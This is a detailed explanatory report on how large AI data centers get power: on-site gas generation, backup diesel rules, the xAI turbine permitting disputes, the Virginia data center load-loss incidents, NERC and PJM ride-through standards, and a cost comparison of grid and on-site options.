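| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time to start | Efficiency | CO2, tons per MWh | Cost to build, per kW |
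|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine, combined cycle | 400 MW or more | One to several hours | 50–57% | 0.32–0.36 | $2,000–3,000 |
| Large turbine alone | 100–450 MW | 10–30 minutes | 34–39% | 0.46–0.53 | $1,000–2,000 |
| Small turbine | 5–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | 28–38% | 0.47–0.64 | $1,500–2,500 |
| Reciprocating engine | 2–20 MW | 2–10 minutes | 38–45% | 0.40–0.47 | $1,500–2,500 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | Many hours from cold | 45–55% | 0.33–0.40 | $3,000–5,000 |
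| Nuclear reactor | 50–1,100 MW | A day or more | About 33% | None on site | $8,000–15,000 |

Turbines and engines also emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Catalysts can remove about 90 percent of the NOx. Fuel cells emit very little NOx because they don't burn the gas. Engines also let some unburned methane escape, which adds to their effect on the climate.

Solar panels with batteries produce no emissions on site but take up a lot of land. If panels in a sunny region average a quarter of their rated output, a steady 300 MW requires at least 1,200 MW of panels, covering perhaps 7,000 acres. Supplying 300 MW for 15 hours without sun requires 4,500 MWh of batteries. At $1.2 million per MW of panels and $250,000 per MWh of storage, the system would cost about $2.6 billion, or $8,600 for each kilowatt of steady supply. The site would still need another source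 for a cloudy week. Solar makes more sense for saving fuel at a site that also has gas generators.

Nuclear plants take too long to build to serve as a bridge. Ontario's first BWRX-300, a 300 MW reactor that would almost exactly match the example site, is due around 2030. The latest large US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2,200 MW and came online seven years late.

### How long the equipment takes to arrive

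Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had 116 GW of orders and reservations in the summer of 2026 and was scheduling deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had a backlog of 35 GW. Earlier that year, S&P Global quoted a Siemens Energy executive as saying that the company was "booked out" until fiscal 2028 and that customers were paying more for faster delivery.

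GE Vernova is on pace to make 20 GW of turbines a year and aims for 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand*. At those rates it would clear its current backlog around the end of 2030, which fits the 2031 delivery date. But the company shipped only 3 GW in the quarter Jaffe covers, and at that pace the backlog would last almost ten years. A buyer who needs a turbine by a certain date should probably allow for some delay.

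Developers have turned to smaller machines instead. GE Vernova's quarterly orders included 61 aeroderivative turbines, Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports. A year earlier, its orders for all turbines other than heavy-duty ones came to 27. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) that suppliers such as the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy and the engine makers Bergen and Wärtsilä have made the turbine shortage much easier to get around than many people feared. In 2025, buyers could often get fuel cells within months and engines in one to two years, though those waits may have grown with demand.

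Data centers were already using fuel cells before the recent announcements. The data center company Equinix had about 75 MW of Bloom's cells running across its US sites in early 2025. Most of those installations were small, whereas a 300 MW site would need about 1,000 of the units in the table, not counting spares.

### Why 300 MW of demand takes more than 300 MW of machines

A site with no grid connection has to keep running while one machine is in maintenance and another has failed. The number of machines it needs is therefore:

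Units to install = (demand ÷ unit size, rounded up) + 2

| Unit size | Units needed to supply 300 MW | Units to install | Installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW engine | 15 | 17 | 340 MW |
| 50 MW turbine | 6 | 8 | 400 MW |
| 100 MW turbine | 3 | 5 | 500 MW |
| 300 MW turbine | 1 | 3 | 900 MW |

Large turbines are a poor choice for an isolated site because each spare is also large. The grid can use them more economically because hundreds of plants share the same reserves.

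Hot weather adds to the requirement because turbines produce less power in hot air. A 50 MW unit might produce 44 MW on a summer afternoon. Six would then supply only 264 MW, so the site would need seven running and nine installed, with a combined rating of 450 MW.

Two spares may also be too few. Suppose one machine is always in maintenance and each of the others is broken 3 percent of the time, independently. With 17 engines, two or more of the remaining 16 would be broken about 8 percent of the time, leaving the site at least 20 MW short. With eight turbines (at their full 50 MW), two or more of the remaining seven would be broken 1.7 percent of the time, but the site would then be at least 50 MW short.

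Adding three engines brings the engine plant to 400 MW, the same as the turbine plant. The 20 engines would then cover the full demand 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent for the eight turbines. The turbine plant would need ten units, or 500 MW, to do as well. Some data center operators want availability of 99.9 percent or better, and small units can let them reach it with much less capacity. These figures don't hold if one event, such as a break in the gas pipeline, disables every machine.

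### Running without the grid

Generators in North America run in step at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If a site suddenly uses less power than its generators produce, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Thousands of heavy rotating machines share the change on the main grid, but an islanded plant, one with no grid connection, has to absorb it alone.

AI training causes unusually sharp changes. Because the chips in a large run calculate and pause in step, the site's power use can swing within a second or less. If a large training run crashes, most of the load can disappear at once. The first effect on frequency is approximately:

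Change in frequency per second = 60 Hz × change in load ÷ (2 × H × running capacity)

H is the number of seconds the spinning machines could supply their rated power from their stored energy alone. For turbines, 4 seconds is a reasonable assumption. If seven 50 MW turbines are running and the load drops by 100 MW, the frequency rises by 60 × 100 ÷ (2 × 4 × 350), or about 2.1 Hz per second. Generators commonly disconnect to protect themselves near 62 Hz, which this site could reach in about a second unless the turbines cut their fuel quickly enough. On a grid with 150,000 MW running, the same drop raises the frequency by only 0.005 Hz per second.

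Batteries respond much faster than turbines or engines, so developers often install batteries alongside them. A battery can absorb the surplus 100 MW within a fraction of a second and return the energy when the chips resume work. A 100 MW swing lasting ten seconds involves only 0.28 MWh, so the battery's power rating matters more than how long it can discharge. Operators can also keep the load steady by having idle chips do useless calculations, but this wastes electricity.

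The same battery can cover for a failed turbine. Replacing 50 MW for the ten minutes a standby unit needs to start takes about 8.3 MWh. Alternatively, the operator can run seven turbines at about 43 MW each and raise the other six to 50 MW if one fails. This uses more fuel, because turbines are less efficient below full power, and the remaining six still need a few seconds to respond.

### Backup generators

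Most large data centers also have diesel generators that start when the grid fails. There are usually enough to power the whole site, including cooling, plus a few spares. Permit guidelines from the state environmental regulator in Virginia (Virginia DEQ, 2025) mention "+1" and "+2" units that are for emergencies only.

The environmental group Sierra Club counted 10,500 diesel generators, totaling nearly 27 GW, at data centers in Northern Virginia (*EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers*, 2026). That is more than five times what data centers in the Dominion zone drew at the July 2025 peak. Spare units and partly filled buildings probably explain much of the difference. Few backup generators can send power to the grid, so most data centers can relieve the grid only by as much as they are drawing from it. The region's backup generators could therefore have relieved the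 grid of about 5 GW at that peak.

Fuel limits how long these generators can run. Tanks typically hold enough for one to three days. At roughly 70 gallons per MWh, a 300 MW site burns about 500,000 gallons a day, or around 60 tanker loads. A long winter storm could make those deliveries difficult when the site needs them.

Air rules are the tighter limit in ordinary operation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets an emergency engine run without an hourly limit in a real emergency, but only 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing. Up to 50 of those hours can be for non-emergency use, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Releases Three Air Permitting Guidance Documents*. Virginia limits an emergency engine to 500 hours a year in total, including emergencies.

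An owner can be paid for running during the 50 hours only under five conditions, listed in EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025):

- The local grid operator or balancing authority orders the engine to run. A balancing authority keeps supply equal to demand in its area.
- The purpose is to prevent a voltage collapse or line overload that could interrupt local supply.
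- The order follows a recognized reliability or emergency procedure.
- The power serves only the site itself or supports the local network.
- The owner, or the operator on its behalf, records who gave the order and under which procedure.

EPA accepted a program at Duke Energy, a utility that acts as its own local balancing authority. In PJM's territory, the balancing authority is PJM. Under EPA's current interpretation, generators in regional grid operators' areas cannot use the 50 hours for demand response, according to an analysis by the vendor BackupPower AI cited in Utility Dive. An owner can instead register a generator for non-emergency use, but it must then meet stricter emission limits. EPA allowed up to 100 hours a year for emergency demand response until a federal appeals court struck down that rule in 2015.

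Virginia has loosened one rule for data center generators and tightened another. Since January 2026, its regulator has accepted that a planned power outage can sometimes count as an emergency, under Virginia DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026). The proposal for this change drew 411 comments. It would let cheaper and dirtier "Tier II" generators run in more situations, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. The tighter rule applies to permit applications received since July 1. The state now presumes that new diesel generators at data centers need catalysts and particulate filters, even if they are only for emergencies, according to Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026).

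During the July 2026 heat wave, the Department of Energy also used emergency orders to let PJM require large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, just before or during forced disconnections. The department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended this authority for several days and reports that PJM nearly had to use it on the evening of July 2. The order exempted hospitals, 911 centers and similar sites, and barred PJM from counting the generators as capacity. The department issued another such order on September 1, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

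According to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, running under these orders is emergency use, so the hours do not count toward the 50-hour limit. But the orders apply only as a last resort in a shortage. PJM would cut its non-firm services well before that point, and an owner who agreed to those cuts by contract would have trouble calling them an emergency. A data center that expects 60 hours of cuts a year therefore cannot plan to cover them with ordinary emergency diesels, and needs either batteries or generators permitted for regular use.

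### Two gas plants for xAI

xAI, the AI company that is now part of SpaceX, has used on-site gas at two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. The company said it built the first stage of the original site, Colossus, in 122 days in 2024. The local grid could not yet supply enough power, so xAI brought in dozens of gas turbines, some of them without permits. In July 2025, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined 247 MW. By then, a new substation was delivering 150 MW from the grid and xAI had begun to remove some of the temporary units. It had also installed large batteries.

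For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It began installing and running them in August 2025, according to a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The state regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they were "mobile" and would stay less than a year. Environmental groups quoted by DeSoto County News said 27 were running without a permit by early 2026. By then, xAI had applied to install 41 permanent ones. In March, the state approved a permit for dozens of turbines despite objections from the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization with members nearby.

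The NAACP sued in April, arguing that federal law requires a permit before a company builds or runs a major source of pollution. Its lawyers at Earthjustice say drone footage showed unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks after EPA ruled that such units need permits. The alleged emissions exceed 5,000 tons of NOx a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, but the court has not yet tested that figure.

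In October, Judge Debra Brown denied the federal government's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On October 30, she also denied xAI's own request. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post that quotes her opinion through CNBC. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The federal rules may still change, because *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”*, a note by the law firm Frantz Ward, describes an EPA plan to treat data center turbines as mobile.

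The two sites show that a developer can get gas power running within months if it can find the machines. They are weaker evidence that it can do so legally that quickly, because turbines ran at both sites before xAI had permits for them. Gas power also looks less temporary at Southaven than at Memphis, given the application for 41 permanent turbines.

### Gas as a bridge to the grid

Speed is the main argument for on-site gas. A data center that would wait four years for a network upgrade can open on its own power and move to the grid later. Until then, it adds nothing to the region's peak, unlike a site that opens on firm service. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, because the grid cannot add capacity quickly enough. But equipment makers may struggle to meet that demand. The 115 GW of announced gas plants is about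 as large as GE Vernova's backlog, which includes orders from utilities around the world.

Critics object first to the pollution. Newsroom America reports that few of the planned plants will use combined-cycle turbines, so most will burn more gas per MWh than an efficient power station. A 300 MW site running all year emits about 1.4 million tons of CO2 at 33 percent efficiency and about 860,000 tons at 55 percent. The average mix of US power plants would emit nearly 1 million tons for the same electricity, since about 40 percent of US generation is nuclear or renewable. Developers can fairly reply that new demand on the grid makes existing gas and coal plants run more, so the average understates the emissions from connecting a data center to the grid. That narrows the difference in CO2, but people who live next to the turbines would still be exposed to their pollution.

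Local harm depends heavily on controls and permits, and regulators are relaxing some checks. In July, EPA (2026) said that its Acid Rain Program, which limits power plant emissions, does not cover plants with no connection to a public grid. The agency has also proposed letting states decide how much public input to allow on permits for smaller sources. S&P Global reports that Ohio supports the proposal because it would give the state more discretion. In *Data center backup power contributes to health risks*, Freedman (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Network argues federal changes like these let on-site generators release dangerous emissions with less oversight.

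Gas supply is a separate problem. At 40 percent efficiency, the 300 MW site burns about 60 million cubic feet of gas a day, and the nearest pipeline may not have that much spare capacity. Cold weather can also freeze wells and raise heating demand. Gas plants made up most of the capacity that failed in PJM during the December 2022 winter storm. The owner can pay for firm pipeline service or install generators that also burn diesel. Both options add cost, and if they fail, an islanded site still cannot draw power from the grid.

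On-site power usually costs more than grid power, partly because of the spare machines and partly because small turbines use more fuel. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, a drop in efficiency from 55 to 33 percent adds about $43 million a year to the 300 MW site's fuel bill. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026), written for the energy institute RMI, argues that a grid connection is cheaper and cleaner and can be fast enough. Developers in a hurry are willing to pay more for on-site power because idle AI chips are also expensive. The case for doing so is strongest where the grid connection is years away, and much weaker where flexible service would let the site open at about the same time.

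A bridge plant can also become permanent. Musfika Mishi of the consultancy BloombergNEF warns of "fossil fuel lock-in", since an owner who has paid for a gas plant has a reason to keep using it. Renting the machines reduces that risk. If the owner keeps the plant after connecting to the grid and has a permit for regular use, it could cover the 100 MW that PJM may cut at peak under non-firm service, without the 50-hour limit that applies to emergency diesels. But the region would then have to supply up to 300 MW more than before, so its planners need to know well in advance when the owner intends to switch to grid power.

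## Keeping the grid stable when data centers disconnect

A data center that switches to its own power helps the grid only if the grid operator can plan for the switch. On July 2, 2026, during the heat wave, PJM came close to ordering large customers onto their backup generators. On July 22, data centers in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW to backup power without warning. Power plants were suddenly producing much more than customers were using, and operators had to cut their output within minutes.

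Losing a large load raises the grid's frequency, as it does at a site that runs on its own plant. It also raises the voltage. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a line, and utilities compensate with devices called capacitor banks. If the current suddenly falls while the capacitors are still on, the voltage overshoots, which can damage equipment and cause more customers to disconnect. According to an article in POWER Magazine, plants already at their minimum output cannot turn down further. The same loss would therefore be harder to manage on a mild spring night than on a busy summer morning.

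### How Virginia lost 1,500 MW in July 2024

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the US grid, subject to FERC's approval. In January 2025 it published *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a short report on a loss of data center load the previous summer.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit, or fault. Breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as designed. Many faults clear by themselves, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so utilities set breakers to close again automatically in case the fault is gone. The breakers at each end of this line tried three times. Both ends made their first attempt together and their other two separately, and each attempt caused another fault because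 the arrester was still broken. Including the original, there were six faults in 82 seconds.

| Seconds after the first fault | Cause | Length of the voltage dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrester fails | 42 milliseconds |
| 0.5 | Both ends reclose | 66 milliseconds |
| 15.9 | End A recloses | 58 milliseconds |
| 21.3 | End B recloses | 50 milliseconds |
| 76.2 | End A recloses again | 66 milliseconds |
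| 81.7 | End B recloses again | 59 milliseconds |

During these faults, the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Data centers protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over at once. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to return the load to the grid manually.

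Many data centers also count voltage dips. If they detect three within a minute, a typical setting, they switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation.

At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data center load left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it disconnected by the data centers' own controls. NERC does not say how many sites were involved, but press accounts report about 60.

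Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to 60 Hz. Voltage peaked 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. Neither rise was dangerous, but NERC published the case because grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant and not for a loss of load on this scale.

Apart from the arrester, all the equipment worked as its owners had set it. The data centers disconnected because repeated reclosing triggered the three-dip rule, so a utility could also reduce the risk by changing how its breakers reclose. NERC advises utilities to consider data centers when they set up automatic reclosing. If the breakers on this line had waited more than a minute after their first attempt, most of the data centers would probably have stayed connected. But after a temporary fault, a longer wait could keep an undamaged line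 out of service for longer.

### The 3,800 MW event of July 2026

Virginia again lost about 1,500 MW of data center load on February 17, 2025. The largest event so far followed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line out of service in northern Virginia. According to preliminary findings that PJM and Dominion described two weeks later, data centers dropped 2,970 MW in response to the fault. This loss of load raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to disconnect another 1,099 MW.

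The two drops add up to more than the net fall PJM recorded, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, perhaps because some load had already returned. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand to acceptable limits within nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes NERC's standards allow.

The second drop is more worrying because it shows that one loss of load can set off another. Frequency was less of a threat. If it rose in the same proportion as in 2024, a loss of 3,800 MW would have raised it by about 0.12 Hz, leaving it far below the 62 Hz at which generators commonly disconnect. Voltage problems are more local, and northern Virginia has an unusually dense cluster of data centers that react to the same voltage dip.

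PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing load, so this fault removed nearly two-fifths of that load. In September, PJM (2026) quoted David Souder, its head of system operations, as calling this type of operation "unsustainable".

### Turning a promised cut into one operators can use

SPP already has a list of operating requirements for large loads. In the June order, FERC suggested a similar list to PJM, though without numerical limits.

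| Requirement | SPP | FERC's suggestion to PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Load forecasts | Hourly forecasts |
| Live data | Real-time telemetry | Telemetry and a set communication channel |
| Monitoring equipment | Yes | Yes, able to record very fast changes; the customer pays |
| Remote disconnection | Yes | Yes, with terms for its use; the customer pays |
| Limit on changes in load | 20 MW per minute | A limit, but no figure |
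| Ride-through | Guidelines | A requirement, but no figure |

Telemetry is a stream of live measurements from the site. Without it, an operator may count on a cut that the site cannot deliver. If the 300 MW site is drawing only 180 MW, an order to cut back to its 200 MW of firm service would not reduce its demand.

Ordinary telemetry arrives every few seconds, too slowly to record a 60-millisecond voltage dip. FERC therefore mentions phasor measurement units, instruments that take many synchronized readings a second. Engineers can use them to see which data centers disconnected, in what order and at what voltage. FERC also mentions detailed computer simulations of very fast electrical changes, which can help predict how a data center will respond to a dip before it connects to the grid.

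Remote disconnection is for a site that ignores an order to cut demand or whose controls fail. The operator opens a breaker, which disconnects the whole site at once. This makes it a poor substitute for a controlled cut, since a 300 MW data center that had to cut only 100 MW would drop all 300. FERC wants PJM to state the conditions for using remote disconnection, such as an emergency or a risk of damage to transmission equipment.

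### What a limit of 20 MW per minute means

A ramp limit caps how fast a site may change its draw from the grid:

Shortest time for a change = change in load ÷ ramp limit

Unless SPP directs otherwise, a data center may shed no more than 20 MW per minute, so shedding 100 MW takes at least five minutes and shedding 300 MW takes at least 15. The limit gives power plants time to adjust their output.

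Computers can change their power use much faster than SPP's limit allows. The London test cluster cut about 30 percent of its power within 40 seconds. A 300 MW site that did the same would shed 90 MW at 135 MW per minute, nearly seven times the limit. Its owner would have to program the workload controls to make changes more gradually, or use a battery to spread out the change.

A battery is also the practical way to handle a crashed training run. If 100 MW of computing stops at once, the site can keep drawing power to charge the battery while it lowers its total draw by 20 MW per minute. The battery's charging rate falls steadily from 100 MW to zero over five minutes, averaging 50 MW, so it absorbs 50 × 5 ÷ 60, or about 4.2 MWh. The operator must leave that much capacity uncharged in case a run crashes.

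The limit matters just as much when load comes back. NERC warned after the 2024 event that an uncontrolled return could cause new problems with voltage and balance. A limit on each site only partly prevents this. Ten sites returning together at 20 MW per minute each would add 1,000 MW in five minutes, so the operator still has to stagger their return.

PJM has not yet chosen a figure for its ramp limits, which it plans to develop in early 2027. Under its proposed five-minute deadline for cuts, a site shedding 100 MW would have to reduce its load at SPP's limit, and a site shedding 300 MW would have to do so three times as fast. PJM will therefore have to make its ramp limits compatible with its deadline.

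### Special protection schemes

Where five minutes is too long, a special protection scheme can make the cut automatically.

Suppose two lines serve the 300 MW site and each can carry 200 MW. Together they can easily supply it, but planners have to assume that either line may fail, which would leave the other carrying 100 MW too much. Without a scheme, the operator has to hold the site to 200 MW whenever a failure would cause an overload, even though both lines are working. With a scheme, the site can draw 300 MW. If a line trips, sensors detect the open breaker and signal the site, which sheds 100 MW before the other line overheats. The site then cuts its demand only after an actual failure, which is rare, instead of for many hours as a precaution.

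But the grid now depends on the scheme, and if the signal fails, the second line may overload and trip as well. The site also loses 100 MW if the scheme acts by mistake. Duplicate sensors and signal paths reduce the risk of a failed signal, which is why FERC requires full redundancy in PJM. Several schemes in one area can also interfere with each other, so engineers have to study them together. Mondaq reports that FERC made the operating practices for these schemes one of the subjects of its co-location case.

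A scheme like this also depends on the data center staying connected. The fault that trips the line causes a voltage dip at the site. If the site's own protection then moves all 300 MW to backup power, the remaining line is safe, but the region loses 200 MW more load than its operators planned. When many sites do the same, the unplanned losses add up, as they did on July 22.

### NERC's standards at the end of 2026

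FERC's transmission tariffs apply to most data centers only through their suppliers, but NERC's standards can bind data centers directly. This is because section 215 of the Federal Power Act covers users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators. NERC must first add data centers to the types of companies it registers.

In May 2026, NERC sent an alert about large computing loads to the utilities and grid operators registered with it. They had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert did not impose any duties on data centers.

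NERC's first registration proposal, published on April 1, would have covered sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kV and have more than 1 MW of computing equipment (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). In August, NERC raised the thresholds and replaced the proposal's single category with separate ones for owners and operators (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The standards now apply starting at 50 MW and 100 kV (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

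If about 60 data centers dropped 1,500 MW in July 2024, they dropped an average of only 25 MW each. Some probably shed only part of their load, and sites built since then are larger, but the higher final threshold may still miss many sites that the April threshold would have covered.

NERC had planned to finish its first standards by the end of the year. On July 16, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made December 31, 2026, a binding deadline, because FERC wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could give. The draft that NERC (2026) opened for comment in August has three new standards, which cover connection studies and modeling data, operating data and communications, and the coordination of protection settings with equipment that records disturbances. NERC also revised two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid.

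Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that the package of standards passed its final ballot in October and that NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November. The standards cannot take effect until FERC approves them. They will give planners better models and records, but PJM says they set no minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance. NERC expects to address ride-through in 2027, and it must give FERC a plan for the second phase by March 1.

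### Ride-through rules for data centers

Rather than wait, PJM asked FERC on November 16 to approve ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more, starting January 16, 2027. PJM (2026) says new sites would have to show they comply before they connect. Existing sites would have a year from that date, or from the start of commercial operation if that is later. This would be a condition of connecting, unlike the routes for bringing generation or accepting cuts. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event.

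The limits PJM staff presented in September show how such a rule works. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) allows a data center to reduce its power draw in proportion to the voltage during a moderate dip, and by as much as it needs during a deep one. Once the voltage returns to between 90 and 110 percent of normal, the site has two seconds to get back to more than 90 percent of its earlier draw. It must also keep its draw within 10 percent of the earlier level while frequency stays between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz.

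Other rules differ on the speed of recovery, repeated dips and existing sites.

| Rule | Main requirement | Existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (September draft limits, November deadlines) | Back above 90% of earlier draw within two seconds | One year to comply |
| ERCOT | Back above 90% within two seconds | Exempt if running, approved for power or under contract by mid-November 2025 |
| MISO (draft) | Back above 90% within one second | Not stated |
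| Dominion | Ride through at least six dips of 50–70 milliseconds | Not stated |
| American Electric Power | Ride through at least two dips in a row | Not stated |

Dominion's rule closely matches the six voltage dips of July 2024. A data center that disconnects after three dips would violate that rule but could still meet American Electric Power's minimum. PJM's September limits cover only one dip at a time, so they would not clearly rule out the three-dip disconnection setting that caused most of the 2024 load loss.

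Better settings will not prevent every disconnection. NERC has also studied cryptocurrency mines that disconnected from the grid during ordinary faults. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2026), which summarizes the findings, warns that improvements are unlikely to help with multi-phase faults, in which the voltage drops on more than one of a line's three conductors.

### Equipment damage and cost

Data center owners have good reason to disconnect from the grid early, because a voltage dip can crash computers, stop cooling equipment and damage both. Under a common industry guideline, a computer's power supply needs to survive a deep dip for only about 20 milliseconds. The dips in July 2024 lasted two to three times as long.

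Ride-through rules apply to the power a site draws from the grid, so its computers can run on a UPS while the voltage is poor. If a site had spent two seconds on batteries after each of the six dips in 2024, it would have used them for about 12 seconds in all, and most data center batteries last for minutes. An owner could object that repeated switching wears out equipment and that several dips in a row may signal a longer outage. These concerns may justify starting the backup generators, but not leaving the load on them for hours after the voltage has recovered.

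Cooling is harder because large chillers can take minutes to restart. PJM's September draft lets cooling equipment disconnect when the voltage falls below 35 percent of normal. If cooling uses 30 percent of a site's power, the site cannot return to 90 percent of its earlier power use until the chillers restart. PJM would presumably have to exclude chillers from the 90 percent test.

The cost depends on what equipment a site already has. Changing a dip counter or the delay on a battery UPS may need little more than new settings and testing, while a rotary UPS that staff reset by hand may need new controls or replacement. PJM's one-year deadline would therefore burden older sites most, which ERCOT largely spared. Registration adds further costs. According to the law firm Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, registered companies must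 comply with NERC's standards and face "substantial" enforcement risk from FERC. Federal law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, replies that firm rules in Texas have not slowed development, and that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to come online. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems to data centers and stands to gain from such rules. His evidence also concerns new sites, whose designers can include the right equipment from the start, so it is little help in estimating the cost of converting the 10,000 MW of data centers that PJM already serves.

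## What each route costs and who carries the risk

For most owners, opening a data center four years early is worth far more than they would lose to a few dozen hours of cuts a year. How much more depends on what the computing earns, which companies seldom disclose, so this comparison uses assumed figures for revenue and profit, along with PJM's auction price and typical equipment costs.

The 300 MW site in the earlier example has lines that can carry only 200 MW at peak, and upgrading them will take four years. Its owner can wait for firm service for all 300 MW. If FERC approves PJM's November proposal, the owner can instead open now with 200 MW of firm contract demand service and 100 MW of non-firm service. The owner can also open now on gas turbines and move to the grid after the upgrade.

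### Three choices for the 300 MW site

Yearly gain over waiting = margin earned by opening early − margin lost in curtailed hours − added equipment and fuel costs

The two margins in this formula differ. An owner who waits to open also delays buying chips, so opening early earns only the profit left after all costs. During a cut, the owner has already paid for the chips, so the site loses all its revenue and saves only the cost of power.

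| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing revenue | $1,000 per MWh the site uses | Assumed |
| Grid power | $80 per MWh, including $13 for capacity | Capacity from PJM's July auction; the rest assumed |
| Chips, building and staff | $770 per MWh | Assumed |
| Profit | $150 per MWh | Revenue less the costs above |
| Turbines | Nine 50 MW units at $2,000 per kW, or $900 million | Middle of the 2025 price range; nine units allow for summer heat |
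| Gas and maintenance | $51 per MWh | Gas at $4 per million British thermal units, 33% efficiency; all assumed |
| Yearly cost of equipment | 20% of its purchase price | Assumes it loses half its value in four years and financing costs 10% |

At full load the site uses 2,628,000 MWh a year, so opening early earns 2,628,000 × $150, or $394 million a year. Each hour that PJM cuts 100 MW costs 100 × ($1,000 − $80), or $92,000.

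| Choice | Margin from opening early | Margin lost in cuts | Added costs | Yearly gain over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for firm service | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 200 MW firm, 100 MW non-firm, 60 hours of cuts | $394 million | $6 million | −$11 million | $400 million |
| Own turbines | $394 million | $0 | $105 million | $289 million |

The non-firm choice lowers the owner's costs because PJM buys no capacity for that 100 MW. The owner avoids paying for 94 MW of accredited capacity, at $325 per megawatt-day. A discount on non-firm transmission would save more, but some new charges would offset it. PJM (2026) told its members in July that suppliers using the new services must pay certain administrative and redispatch costs.

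The turbines add $180 million a year in equipment costs and $135 million in gas and maintenance, but the site buys $210 million less grid power. The owner also risks late delivery, and would lose a year's gain if the turbines arrived a year late.

These results depend heavily on the assumed profit. At $50 per MWh instead of $150, the owner would gain only about $27 million a year from the turbines, but still about $137 million from non-firm service. Below $40, the owner would do better to wait than to use the turbines.

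### How many hours of cuts are too many

| Alternative for the owner | Better than accepting cuts to 100 MW above |
|---|---|
| Firm service for all 300 MW, if available without a wait | 120 hours a year |
| A 400 MWh battery, if no cut lasts more than four hours | 220 hours |
| 120 MW of gas engines that cover the cuts | 520 hours |
| Turbines for the whole site | 1,260 hours |
| Opening with only 200 MW | 1,550 hours |

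Each threshold is the alternative's yearly cost divided by $92,000 per hour. At $250,000 per MWh, the battery costs $100 million, or $20 million a year, which gives a threshold of about 220 hours. The engines, at $2,000 per kW, cost $48 million a year.

For the 60 hours of cuts expected in an ordinary year, the cheapest response is to turn off a third of the computing. ICF's extreme case of 300 to 400 hours would justify a battery if it happened every year, though some of those cuts would probably last longer than the battery could. In the modeled case where Virginia data centers face more than 550 hours of cuts, engines would be worth buying, provided the owner has a permit to run them regularly. An owner with engines for the last 100 MW would have little reason to buy turbines for the whole site. They make sense where the grid can offer no useful service for years. Buying them would then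 be better than waiting for the grid, unless breakdowns shut the whole site for more than about 1,000 hours a year.

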